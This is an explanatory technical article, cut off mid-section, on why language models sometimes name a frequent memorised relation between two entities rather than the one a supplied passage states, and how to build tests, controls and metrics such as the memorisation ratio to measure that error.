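# Why language models give a frequent relation instead of the one a passage states, and how to test for and correct it

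## The error and the terms needed to describe it

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can answer from the text a user gives it or from what it learned from a huge body of training text. What it learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. When a user supplies a passage and asks how two people or things in it are connected, the answer should come from the passage. Sometimes the model answers from its weights instead and names a connection that was common in its training text.

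In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked, "What's the relation between Bill Gates and Microsoft in the given context?" The model had to choose between "founder" and "visitor" and reply in one word. It chose "founder". Gates did found Microsoft, but the sentence reports only a visit. The researchers use the example to introduce a remedy that replaces the names with placeholders. This single example shows that the error can happen, but not how often it does.

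### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from relation extraction, the task of naming the relation that a text expresses between two given entities. An entity is a person, company, place or other named thing, and a relation is the way two entities are connected, such as founder of, owner of or producer of. Researchers write a fact as a triple. *Neural relation extraction* (Aydar, Bozal and Ozbay, 2020) uses the notation (h, r, t), which means that entity h has relation r with entity t. For example, the triples (Bill Gates, founder, Microsoft) and (Bill Gates, visitor, Microsoft) can both be true. A knowledge graph, such as DBpedia, is a large collection of triples.

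The passage is the text that comes with the question; many papers call it the context. The stated relation is the one the passage expresses between the two entities, either explicitly or by implication. *Explicit vs. Implicit Biographies* (2025) stresses that some texts spell a relation out and others require the reader to infer it using common sense. "Visitor" is implied, since the word is not in the sentence. A strict reader could object that Gates visited a building and not a company, but this matters little when the only options are "visitor" and "founder", because the sentence supports the first and not the second.

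The wording around the names determines the stated relation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* with the sentence "Mary gave birth to Jerry", which still describes a parent and a child if the names are replaced with those of any other two people.

Parametric knowledge, or memory for short, is what the model has stored in its weights during training. The prior is narrower, covering only the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers without the passage. If q is the question about the pair, c the passage and r a relation, the prior is p(r | q), and the model answers from p(r | c, q) when it has the passage. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with two examples. If a model is told that Harry hugged Voldemort and is asked how friendly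 the two are, the large amount of training text about their enmity would probably influence its answer. If it is told that Susie hugged Alia, it has little information about the two besides the hug.

The closed-book answer is the model's answer to the same question without the passage. It is the easiest way to see which answer the prior makes most likely.

Two other terms are easily confused with the prior. The frequent relation is the one most often expressed in the training text between the two entities, or between entities of their kind. It is a property of the text, whereas the prior is a property of the model, and it takes evidence to show that the first produces the second. Entity bias means predicting a relation from the entities' names instead of from the text around them. For example, a model that saw "countries of residence" with Switzerland far more often than any other relation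 in training may predict that relation for a sentence that doesn't mention where anyone lives. Names are still useful, because they show whether an entity is a person, a firm or a city, and distinguishing "born in city" from "born in country" requires knowing what kind of place a name refers to. Entity bias also often leads to the right answer, because passages tend to repeat well-known facts.

An override is an error in which the model answers with the relation its prior favours most, m, although the passage states a different relation, s. If the passage supports "visitor" and the prior favours "founder", answering "employee" is a different error, probably a misreading. The Gates example does not fully establish an override because it does not include GPT-3.5's closed-book answer, though that answer would very likely be "founder".

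Context-faithfulness means answering from the given passage when the question is about that passage. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, measure the lack of it with the memorisation ratio, which they take from earlier work on question answering. The ratio is the number of memorised answers divided by the sum of memorised answers and answers that follow the passage. If a model gives the memorised answer to 30 questions out of 100, the passage's answer to 50 and something else to 20, its ratio is 30/80, or 0.375. A perfectly faithful model scores 0. The calculation leaves out the 20 other answers, so a low ratio does not by itself show that a model reads the passage correctly.

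### Three cases

Studies of context-faithfulness often put together situations that differ in what the passage contains and in what a correct answer is.

**Several true relations.** The two entities are connected in more than one way, and the passage states one of them. For example, Brad Pitt both produced the film *Moneyball* and starred in it. Lo and Lim (2023), in *On Exploring the Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, accept either relation when they ask about this pair without a passage. But if the question is about a passage that says Pitt produced the film, only "producer" is correct. Their test with passages includes another such pair, Tom Hanks and the company Playtone. The Gates sentence is also an example.

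A **contradiction** occurs when the passage conflicts with something the model has memorised. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) use the sentence "The capital of Poland is London", taken from earlier work, and then ask for the capital of Poland. If the question is about the passage, the correct answer is London. The passage can also be true. For example, if a model learned that Argentina were football's world champions, any accurate report of Spain's victory in the 2026 final contradicts its memory.

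This case is usually called a knowledge conflict, or more exactly a context-memory conflict. Other knowledge conflicts are between two passages or between two things in the model's own memory. Most of the standard examples concern an entity, such as a city, team or chief executive. A conflict over a relation would arise if a passage called Mary the sister of Jerry but the model had memorised that she is his mother. This is a contradiction because she cannot be both. But a person can be both the founder of a place and a visitor to it, so a person and a place can have several true relations.

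The difference affects how far the model's answer can be defended. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that users usually want models to follow the passage over memory, but also want them to resist false information planted in a prompt. Sticking to Warsaw may therefore be useful. The same defence doesn't apply to "founder" in the Gates example, because the visit didn't contradict anything the model had learned.

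In cases of **no stated relation**, the passage mentions one or both entities but states no relation between them, and the model supplies one anyway. Zhou and colleagues give the passage "Bill Gates was born in Seattle, Washington" and ask whether Gates is the founder of Microsoft. The correct answer is "I don't know". In relation extraction, the correct answer is usually a label such as "no_relation". A 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues includes a news sentence about a woman called Bibi, who refused her fellow farmhands' demands that she convert to Islam. The names suggest the relation "religion", but the correct label for Bibi and Islam is "no_relation".

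Common definitions of faithfulness barely account for pairs of entities with several true relations. Zhou and colleagues divide the subject into knowledge conflict and abstention, the ability to decline to answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, ask that a model answer correctly when the passage suffices and abstain when it does not. Anyone using these categories will either leave out pairs with several true relations or classify them as conflicts, even though the relations don't contradict each other. Results about contradictions may also apply to such pairs, but that needs checking.

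### True statements that are wrong answers

The override in the opening example is hard to catch because "Gates founded Microsoft" is true. The obvious safeguard, a fact-checker that compares answers with an encyclopedia, would accept that answer.

The relevant distinction is between faithfulness and factuality. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness as consistency with the source the model was meant to work from, and factuality as agreement with world knowledge. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) turn these definitions into two tests of the separate claims in an answer. An answer fails the faithfulness test if it contains a claim that the reference does not support. It fails the factual test if a claim contradicts the reference or if a specific, checkable claim is untrue. An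 answer that adds a true claim the reference does not support therefore fails the faithfulness test but can pass the factual one.

Valjakka and colleagues work on question answering, and their references are short answers that they treat as correct. A passage can be wrong, so a pure fact-checker has to set it aside and ask only whether the answer is true. Applied to the examples above, with an example about Twitter from Zhou and colleagues, the two checks give these verdicts:

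| Passage | Answer from memory | Does the passage support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates went to Microsoft Building 99 | founder of Microsoft | no | yes |
| Pitt produced *Moneyball* | starred in *Moneyball* | no | yes |
| The capital of Poland is London | Warsaw | no | yes |
| Musk is the CEO of Twitter (early 2023) | Jack Dorsey | no | no |
| Gates was born in Seattle | founder of Microsoft | no | yes |
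| Bibi refused to convert to Islam | Islam is Bibi's religion | no | no |

A faithfulness check catches all six errors. A fact-checker catches the outdated answer about Dorsey, which the model learned from before the change of management, and the mistake about Bibi's religion. When several relations are true, a fact-checker catches nothing, because the wrong answer is also a true relation. When the passage contradicts the model's memory, it catches the error only if the passage is right. When the passage states no relation, it catches the model's guess only if the guess is false. Zhang and colleagues call a correct answer that the passage does not support "internal knowledge leakage".

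People use the word "hallucination" for both failures, which obscures the difference between them. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, uses the word in the faithfulness sense. If a passage says that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless therefore counts as a hallucination, even though the statement is true.

### Two questions about one pair

Override occurs when a model answers which relation holds in the world, although the user asked which relation a passage states. Several relations hold between Gates and Microsoft, including founder and former chief executive, but only the one the passage states answers the user's question.

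So "founder" is wrong only relative to what the user asked. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) sorts tasks by where the knowledge should come from. Some tasks call for the passage alone, some call for only the model's own knowledge and make the passage a distraction, and others call for the model to report both. If the user had wanted to know what GPT-3.5 had learned about Gates and Microsoft, "founder" would have been a better answer than "visitor". Whoever runs the test therefore needs to make clear which source the question is about. "What is the relation between Bill Gates and Microsoft?" placed underneath a passage is ambiguous, so "founder" is a partly defensible answer. The Gates example removed the ambiguity by including the words "in the given context".

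People have made the same mistake when labelling training data. Marking sentences by hand is slow, so researchers in relation extraction turned to distant supervision, which takes a pair of entities from a knowledge graph, collects the sentences that mention both, and automatically labels each sentence with the relation in the graph. *Relation Extraction* (2017) states only that such a sentence "might express" the relation, but the label treats it as if it does. Aydar and colleagues mention a sentence about how Gates's greatest mistake cost Microsoft 400 billion dollars, which would be labelled "founder". In an example from *Are Noisy Sentences Useless for Distant Supervised Relation Extraction?* (2019), a sentence that expresses "born in" is labelled "president of" because the graph lists that relation for the same pair. Each label gives a relation that holds between the two entities, whether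 or not the sentence expresses it, and a system trained on these labels is rewarded for doing the same.

### Where the error matters

The error does the clearest harm when databases are built from text. The purpose of reading new documents is to learn what they add, and an override replaces that new information with something the model already had. When several relations are true of the same pair, the damage is nearly invisible. The database gains a correct entry for the founder of Microsoft, but the cited source never mentions the founding, and the visit it does mention is lost. When the text states no relation, the entry may be false, and Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement*, warn that such entries add noise to the extracted knowledge. Instructions can make this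 worse. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt that forbids the answer "no relation" and tells the model to pick the closest relation from a list, so the model has no correct option when the text states none.

The error also matters in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents the system looks up. People set up such systems because the model's memory may be out of date or lack their own files, so an answer from memory defeats the purpose. Summaries of news about well-known people carry a similar risk. If a story says that a famous actor produced a film, a model that has read a great deal about the actor may write that the actor starred in it.

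## Testing with entity pairs that have several true relations

A test for override needs entity pairs with at least two true relations, so that the model can give a true answer that the passage doesn't state. Lo, Tsai, Lim and Hwang included such pairs in their 2023 study, the source of the *Moneyball* example. They reported that models given a passage "frequently err by producing the more popular relation". They give examples of this error, but their accuracy figures don't measure how often it occurs.

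### The 2023 test

Lo and colleagues drew 100 random triples from DBpedia, hid the relation in each, and asked three OpenAI models (text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4) to supply it. Newer models have long since replaced all three. The prompt named the two entities and asked for a DBpedia "ontology property" (one of DBpedia's own relation names) that would complete a triple found in DBpedia. It included no source text, so the models had to answer from memory.

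For a second test, the researchers added a paragraph from the entities' Wikipedia pages for each pair. They checked by hand that the paragraph mentioned both entities and that each question had only one correct relation. The new prompt asked the model to "form one single relation which reflects the relationship between them in the context", so the question was clearly about the passage. Neither prompt included worked examples or a list of relations to choose from.

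Lo and colleagues marked the answers by hand and averaged each of two scores over ten runs. Hard accuracy requires a triple that exists in DBpedia, with the relation named as DBpedia names it. Soft accuracy accepts any factually correct answer, however the model words it. For example, DBpedia connects William Thomas Hamilton to Boonsboro, Maryland, by the relation "birthPlace", so "birthPlace" passes on both scores, while "bornIn" and "birthLocation" pass only on soft accuracy.

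The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Hard, no passage | Soft, no passage | Hard, with passage | Soft, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 47.6 | 87.4 | 63.2 | 76.4 |
| ChatGPT | 53.8 | 82.6 | 72.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4 | 48.6 | 90.2 | 74.2 | 83.5 |

With the passage, hard accuracy rose by 16 to 26 points and soft accuracy fell by 4 to 11. The fall in soft accuracy doesn't measure how often memory overrides the passage, because it combines every kind of reading error with a stricter standard for correct answers. For example, DBpedia lists Tom Hanks as a founder, the owner and a key person of Playtone. All three answers are correct without a passage, but only "founder" is correct when the passage is about the founding. A model that answered "owner" both times would therefore lose a point on the second test without having changed its answer.

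The scores with the passage give a rough upper limit on how often the models overrode the stated relation. If the markers accepted only that relation, every override is among the answers that failed on soft accuracy, which were 23.6% for text-davinci-003, 21.6% for ChatGPT and 16.5% for GPT-4. The true rates would be lower, because these failures also include misreadings and invalid answers. Even this limit is uncertain, because the paper reuses its earlier definition of soft accuracy for the second test, and that definition would accept any true relation, such as "owner".

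### The two reported errors

Lo and colleagues print two examples of the error. In one, the passage says that Hanks and the producer Gary Goetzman founded Playtone, an American film and television production company, in 1998. Text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 answered "founder", and ChatGPT answered "owner". ChatGPT's answer looks like an override, but it could also have inferred "owner" from the passage, because people who found a company usually own at least part of it at the start. ChatGPT's closed-book answer for this pair would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't give it.

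The other example is about Brad Pitt and the film *The Big Short*. Lo and colleagues count "producer", the answer from ChatGPT and GPT-4, as correct and "starring", the answer from text-davinci-003, as an error. But the passage comes from the film's Wikipedia article, which cites a report in *Variety* that Pitt would star in the film with Christian Bale and Ryan Gosling and would also produce it. The text states both relations, so "starring" is faithful to it. This item passed the manual check for a single correct relation, and others may have too.

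That leaves one fairly good example. Lo and colleagues write "frequently" without giving a number, and they don't report how many of the 100 pairs had more than one relation in DBpedia. They also didn't measure popularity. They write that "owner" and "starring" are more likely to connect the entities than the correct relations are. That is plausible for Pitt, who is best known as an actor, but less obvious for Playtone, since short descriptions of companies often name the founder.

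The paper also sorts errors into two types of hallucination, neither of which covers override. A content hallucination is a false relation, such as a marriage between Kate Winslet and Jamie Foxx. An ontology hallucination breaks DBpedia's rules about which kinds of entity a relation can connect, for example by giving Foxx as the location of a town. "Hanks owns Playtone" is true and breaks no rule, so a tester who counted only these two types would miss the override.

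### Newer models on standard benchmarks

Models from 2026 still make many mistakes in relation extraction. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 sentences from seven general benchmarks, each with two marked entities and a list of permitted relations. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.66 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model names wrong relations or misses right ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 on CoNLL04, which has five relations, but 0.53 on TACRED, which has 41 relations and uses news and web text. A model with only half a billion weights, which the researchers had trained on the benchmarks, averaged 0.83.

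These scores don't distinguish overrides from other errors, because each item has only one correct label and a true relation that the sentence doesn't state counts the same as a misreading. Answers also had to match the label exactly, which penalises a model for its wording. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a permitted label so rarely that the researchers left it out of the comparison.

On two literary benchmarks, Christou and Tsoumakas also averaged F1 by relation, which gives rare relations as much weight as common ones. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.58 to 0.50 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.53 to 0.41, so both models did worse on relations that were rare in those benchmarks. This is weak evidence about whether frequent relations override stated ones, because a relation can be rare in a benchmark but common in training text. Many of the rare labels were also stray labels that GPT-4o, an older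 model, added while annotating one of the benchmarks.

Ordinary benchmarks can also hide the error. *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (2023) found that the entity names alone point to the correct relation in more than 70% of the items in TACRED and two revised versions of it. A model that ignored the sentence could still get these items right. To find overrides, a tester has to choose items in which memory and the passage lead to different answers.

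### Choosing pairs and counting relations

The easiest source of pairs is a knowledge graph, where a query can return every pair that has at least two relations. Human-annotated documents are another source. According to *Document-level Relation Extraction with Relation Correlations* (2022), the training set of DocRED, a collection based on Wikipedia articles, contains 2,466 entity pairs with more than one relation, and the training set of DWIE, a similar collection, contains 2,880. These pairs already come with text, but the labels cover whole documents, so the tester still has to find a passage that states one relation and not the other.

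Two relations are unsuitable for this test if one implies the other. If a passage states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, it follows that Warsaw is in Poland, so the passage supports both answers. "Founder" and "owner" have nearly the same problem. "Producer" and "actor" are a better choice because neither implies the other.

The next step is to estimate which of the two relations is more frequent. Researchers often count how many times two names occur together to estimate how often text states their relation, as *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) does. These counts can show that a model has read more about one pair than another, but they can't rank two relations of the same pair, because "Hanks founded Playtone" and "Hanks owns Playtone" get the same count. The method in *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), which uses such counts to reward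 a model for factual sentences, has the same limit. It extracts a triple from each sentence, discards the relation and looks up how often the two entities occur together in Wikipedia.

The search therefore has to include words for the relation. Infini-gram, a search index for very large text collections, can count the places where several terms occur near each other. One query could ask for "Tom Hanks" and "Playtone" together with "founded", "founder" or "established", and another for the same names with "owns", "owned" or "owner". *Counting Clues* (2025), which used the tool to count how often diagnoses occur alongside other medical concepts, describes its limits:

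- A group of alternative words can have at most four members, so longer lists need several queries.
- The terms must lie within 1,000 tokens of each other, a token being a word or part of a word.
- If any of the terms occurs more than 500,000 times, the count for the combination is only an estimate.

A stretch of 1,000 tokens can cover several paragraphs, so the word "owner" in it may refer to someone else entirely. A shorter distance helps, but it is still necessary to read a sample of the hits. The estimate is then

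frequency of the relation ≈ number of hits × share of sampled hits that state the relation.

Suppose a search with words for founding returns 400 hits, and 40 of 50 sampled hits say that Hanks founded Playtone. The estimated number of hits that state this relation is 320. If a search with words for owning returns 600 hits, but only 10 of 50 sampled hits say that Hanks owns Playtone, the estimate is 120. Ranking the relations by raw counts would wrongly put owning first.

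The counts should come from the text on which the model trained. For GPT-5.4 and other models whose training data is secret, a public collection such as Dolma has to serve as a substitute. The version of Dolma that *Counting Clues* searched has 3.4 billion documents. OLMo is more convenient, because its developers publish the training data as well as the model. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) counts names in the three published sets of training data for OLMo 3. It matches only the literal names, so a document that contains "Hanks" but never "Tom Hanks" could be missing from the count. The 2025 study of linear representations counted names in the batches of text that OLMo received during training, which makes it possible to know what the model had read by any given stage.

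### Finding a passage for each relation

Each entity pair needs two passages, one stating the rarer relation and one stating the frequent relation. An override occurs when the model gives the frequent relation for the first passage. The second passage is a control, because a model that confuses the two relations for some reason unrelated to frequency will make mistakes on it too.

The two passages have to be about equally difficult. *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark for how memory affects reasoning over a text, criticises earlier work for comparing scores on a fictional dataset with scores on a separate factual one, because one dataset may be harder. It adds that regenerating a passage to change the facts can also change the sentence structure and the position of the evidence. For pairs with several true relations, both passages should therefore be similar in length, use the same names and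 state the relation equally explicitly. If one says "Pitt starred in the film" and the other only mentions that Pitt helped to raise the money for it, the model may fail on the second because that passage is vague.

Passages from real documents are more realistic, but they are hard to match, and a model may have memorised a well-known Wikipedia paragraph word for word. Sentences written for the test are easy to match and new to the model, but they are simpler than most documents people use, so a low error rate on them may not carry over to those documents.

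Someone then has to check that each passage states only one of the pair's relations. The safest way is to show two people the passage without the intended answer and ask them whether it states, implies or does neither for each of the pair's true relations. A passage stays in the test only if both people find exactly one relation in it. The paragraph about *The Big Short* would fail this check unless the mention of Pitt as an actor were cut. The checkers should also confirm that the names are marked correctly, since *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* found wrong entity annotations in more than 10% of TACRED's test items.

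### Free answers or fixed options

Free answers show which relation the model produces when nobody suggests one, but they take a lot of work to mark. In *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2023) tested GPT-3 with example answers in the prompt and asked people to review answers that exact matching had marked as false positives. The reviewers judged 51.67% of these correct on a dataset of drug side effects and 50.27% on CoNLL04. In one case, the expected answer was that Charles Guiteau killed President Garfield, and the model's answer was that Garfield was "Shot_By" Guiteau. An exact-match test for override would therefore count many differences in wording as errors.

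Another language model can mark the answers, but the result depends on how strict it is. *RELRaE* (2025) used a language model to name relations and judge the names, then compared its judgements with a human expert's. Agreement was 41.7% when only names the model rated "Yes" or "Likely" counted as acceptable, and 93.3% when "Possible" counted too. Leniency is a particular risk in a test for override, where the marker may accept "owner" for "founder" because Hanks does own Playtone. The marker therefore needs the passage and an instruction to reject relations that are true but not the one the passage states.

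Free answers also encourage a model to name a relation where there may be none. Aguda, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models*, compared three prompts on items that annotators had labelled "no relation", taken from TACRED and from REFinD, a dataset of company financial reports. One prompt left GPT-4 free to name any relation, another gave it a list but let it propose something else, and the third required an answer from the list. The ranges below cover two settings for the randomness of the output:

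| Prompt | What the researchers counted | REFinD | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | new relation proposed | 82% | 77–82% |
| List, with other answers allowed | new relation proposed | 7–10% | 27–28% |
| List only | unsupported relation given | under 0.1% | 14–15% |

Aguda and colleagues treat the newly proposed relations as valid but missing from the dataset's list. Some probably are, but the study relied mainly on automated measures, so it can't establish how many GPT-4 made up. It also found that rewording the prompt can raise how often a model names a relation from under a tenth of the time to about four-fifths.

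A fixed list of options makes answers easy to mark, but the list has to contain the right answer. When it didn't, GPT-4 sometimes named a better relation in its reasoning, such as "owner of" or "shareholder of", and then answered "no relation" because that was the closest option. For an override test, the list should contain both true relations of the pair, a few false ones and an option for "not stated". The list in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* includes both "founded_by" and "owned_by", so a model tested on Playtone could choose between them. It also has "location", "headquarters_location" and "located_in_admin", and more than one of these would be defensible for some passages. A short definition and an example sentence for each option reduce the overlap. *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026) defines its relation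 types this way.

Listing the possible answers can also distort the result. The list suggests the frequent relation to a model that might not otherwise have given it, and with four options a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Christou and Tsoumakas found that the small models they had trained scored 3.2 points higher on average when the prompt did not list the labels. Those models had already learned the labels in training, so the result may not apply to GPT-5.4 or Claude, but it shows that a list can affect scores. A sensible compromise is to use fixed options for the main test and free answers for a smaller sample. If overrides appear only with fixed options, the list is probably causing some of them.

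### Counting the errors

With two passages for each pair, the tester can compare errors in both directions. Let f be the frequent relation and r the rarer one. The quantity of interest is

D = P(answer f | passage states r) − P(answer r | passage states f).

Suppose a test has 200 pairs. The model answers with the frequent relation on 30 of the passages that state the rarer one, and makes the opposite mistake on 8 of the passages that state the frequent one. D is then 0.15 − 0.04, or 0.11. If the model had made 30 mistakes in each direction, D would be zero. The model would be confusing the two relations, but with no sign that it favours the frequent one. The 2023 test by Lo and colleagues had only one passage for each pair, so it couldn't distinguish these two cases.

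A positive D shows that the model favours the frequent relation across the set of pairs as a whole. To call a particular answer an override, the tester also needs the model's closed-book answer for that pair.

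## Comparing the answer with what the model has memorised

The closed-book answer helps to separate an override from a misreading. A model might answer "owner" when given the passage about the founding of Playtone. If it also answers "owner" without the passage, an override is a plausible explanation. If it answers "founder" without the passage, its memory favoured the right relation, so it probably misread the passage.

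### Finding the prior

The closed-book question should match the question about the passage as closely as possible, with the same names and options. The tester removes only the passage and phrases that refer to it, such as "in the given context", and changes the option "not stated" to "don't know".

The closed-book question also needs a separate conversation. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave models about 450 factual questions, each with a false sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time when given only the sentence and the question, but 85.1% of the time when the conversation already contained its own closed-book answer. For GPT-5.5, the rate fell from 98.4% to 84.0%. Part of the fall may be due to the words "New source disagrees", which appeared only in the longer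 conversation. The questions asked for entities, such as a film's director, rather than relations, but asking the closed-book question first in the same conversation could also make a model less likely to follow the relation a passage states.

One closed-book answer is not enough. A model that answers "owner" 55% of the time and "founder" 45% of the time has only a weak preference, but a single answer of "owner" would make it look like a model that always says "owner". Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, therefore collected 100 answers to each question, using 20 paraphrases. They left the model's normal randomness on, since a model set to always choose its likeliest next word would give much the same answer each time. They then applied four statistical tests in order:

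1. Are more than half of the answers refusals or answers outside the list of options?
2. Do the remaining answers look like random guesses?
3. Do they favour some of the options over the rest?
4. Does one option clearly lead?

Xiao and colleagues call a model's knowledge "absent" if it fails to give valid answers or only guesses, "conflicting" if two or more options share the lead, and "consistent" if one option leads. They also record whether the leading options include the correct answer. This doesn't suit pairs with several true relations, because "founder" and "owner" can both be correct without a passage. For these pairs, the tester only needs to know whether one relation clearly leads.

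For example, suppose that of 100 closed-book answers, 64 are "owner", 28 are "founder" and 8 are something else. If the model had no preference between the first two, a lead this large for "owner" would occur less than once in a thousand tests. A lead at least as large as 50 to 42 would occur more than one time in five, so the tester should record a pair with that split as having no clear prior.

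Some measures of uncertainty don't detect this difference. A model that gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% has a single most likely answer, while one that gives them 45%, 45% and 10% does not. Entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, is about 1.37 bits for both.

### Sorting the answers

The next step is to sort the model's answers when it is given the passage into three groups: the stated relation, the memorised relation and anything else. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues did this for entities in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They took questions whose answer was a name, date or number and replaced that answer throughout the passage. One altered passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the question asks whom the United States fought in the First World War. "Taiwan" follows the passage,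 "Germany" comes from memory, and any other answer goes in the third group.

Longpre and colleagues read 40 answers from the third group in their main test. In 19 cases the model had made up an answer that wasn't in the passage, in 7 it had picked an unrelated phrase from the passage, and in 5 it had given a different but correct answer. Strict matching had put another 8 in the wrong group, because 5 were versions of the passage's answer, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", and 3 were versions of the original answer. In a test of relations, the tester can avoid some of these matching mistakes by listing acceptable wordings for each relation in advance, such as "founder", "founded" and "established".

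Some answers, such as "Hanks founded and owns Playtone", name two relations. A program that searches for keywords would put this answer in whichever group it checks first, so such answers need their own group.

Current models may also point out that the passage conflicts with what they have memorised. In most of the tests in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), which also used question answering, models usually gave the passage's answer. GPT and Claude kept their memorised answer most often, and all the models were more likely to keep it when they pointed out the conflict. The tester should count "The passage says London, but the capital of Poland is Warsaw" separately from plain "Warsaw", because the first also tells the user what the passage says. Saving the model's reasoning, where it is available, also helps, because Gemini and two open-weight models often noted a conflict there but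 left it out of the explanation for the user.

### Calculating the memorisation ratio

Longpre and colleagues summarise the sorted answers with the memorisation ratio, which Zhou and colleagues later adopted. In symbols:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

Here p_o is the share of memorised answers and p_s the share that follow the passage.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions about passages. It gives the stated relation 120 times, the memorised relation 30 times and something else 50 times. Three figures describe the result:

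- The memorisation ratio is 30 / (30 + 120), or 20%.
- The error rate is (30 + 50) / 200, or 40%.
- The share of errors that match memory is 30 / 80, or 37.5%.

Each figure leaves something out, as a comparison with three other invented models shows:

| Model | Stated | Memorised | Other | M | Error rate | Errors that match memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the example) | 120 | 30 | 50 | 20% | 40% | 37.5% |
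| B | 12 | 3 | 185 | 20% | 94% | 1.6% |
| C | 192 | 3 | 5 | 1.5% | 4% | 37.5% |
| D | 120 | 0 | 80 | 0% | 40% | 0% |

B has the same memorisation ratio as A but almost never gives the stated relation. D has the same error rate as A but never gives the memorised answer, so a remedy for override wouldn't help it. Memory accounts for the same share of errors in C as in A, but C makes only eight errors. A report on a model should therefore give all three counts.

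Longpre and colleagues found a real case like D when they tested models that can only copy a phrase from the passage. The memorisation ratio was close to zero, as expected, because the original answer no longer appeared in the passage. Yet on questions they had answered correctly before the substitution, these models gave neither the original answer nor the substitute at least 15% of the time.

### Checking that memory is the cause

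The 30 answers in the example match what the model has memorised, but that doesn't prove that memorisation caused them. "Owner" is a natural guess for the relation between any person and company, so a model that processes the passage poorly might give that answer even for people who don't appear in its training data.

To check this, the tester can run the same 200 passages with invented names and count how often the model gives the relation it had memorised for the real pair. If the count is still 30, the test gives no evidence that knowledge of the real pairs caused any of the errors. If the count drops to 12, familiarity with the names accounts for about 18 of the original 30, and the share of all errors due to override falls from 37.5% (30 of 80) to 22.5% (18 of 80).

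This subtraction gives only an estimate. Replacing real names with invented ones can make a passage harder to work with, which would increase the count in the control and understate the effect of memory. In *MemoReason*, models did worse on reasoning questions after such a change, though only 1.0–3.2% of their wrong answers reproduced the real-world fact. The change also doesn't remove what the model has learned about people and companies in general. If it has learned to associate people with owning companies, that association may account for some of the 12 answers in the control.

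### Keeping only what the model knows

If a model doesn't favour "owner" without the passage, answering "founder" with the passage doesn't show that it can resist a strong prior. Many studies therefore test only memorised facts, by keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly without the passage.

Longpre and colleagues used a different filter, keeping the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage. This shows that the model could answer the question before the substitution, but it may have read the answer in the passage rather than memorised it. Zhou and colleagues checked for memory directly by asking each question without a passage.

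The filter can reverse the apparent effect of model size. Zhou and colleagues compared four OpenAI models, with 0.3 billion to 175 billion weights, on questions about entities. The larger models generally had a lower memorisation ratio on the questions each model knew, but a higher one on the full set of questions. The results differ because more questions passed the filter for the larger models (121, 132, 756 and 2,773, from the smallest model to the largest).

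In an invented example, two models answer the same 1,000 questions, each paired with a passage that contradicts the usual answer. For simplicity, each model gives the passage's answer whenever it hasn't memorised the usual one.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it knows | 50 | 600 |
| Memorised answers with the passage | 20 | 150 |
| Ratio on known questions | 40% | 25% |
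| Ratio on all questions | 2% | 15% |

Under this assumption, the ratio on all questions is the share of questions whose answers the model has memorised, multiplied by the ratio on those questions. The large model is less likely to override the passage with any one memorised fact, but it has memorised twelve times as many facts, so it overrides the passage more often in total.

The small models may have had a harder test in these 2023 results, because the filter gives each model a different set of questions. The few facts that a small model has memorised are probably the most famous ones, and Jeripity Venkata found that after models had committed to an answer, they were more likely to keep it when the fact was popular. A fairer comparison would use only questions about facts that all the models have memorised.

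Later work supports the result for unfiltered questions. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models tended to repeat memorised answers more often, and that some small models had low rates only because they didn't know the facts.

A tester should report the ratio both for known questions and for all questions. The first shows how strongly the model relies on what it has memorised, while the second is closer to how often a user would see the error. When a pair has several true relations, it should count as known if the model clearly favours the frequent relation without the passage, even though other relations are also correct.

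### Persuasion and susceptibility

The memorisation ratio counts only the final answers, and only when the passage and memory point to different ones. Du and colleagues proposed two scores that use the probabilities of all the possible answers. The persuasion score measures how much one passage c changes the answers to a question q:

ψ(c, q) = Σ_a p(a | c, q) log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)].

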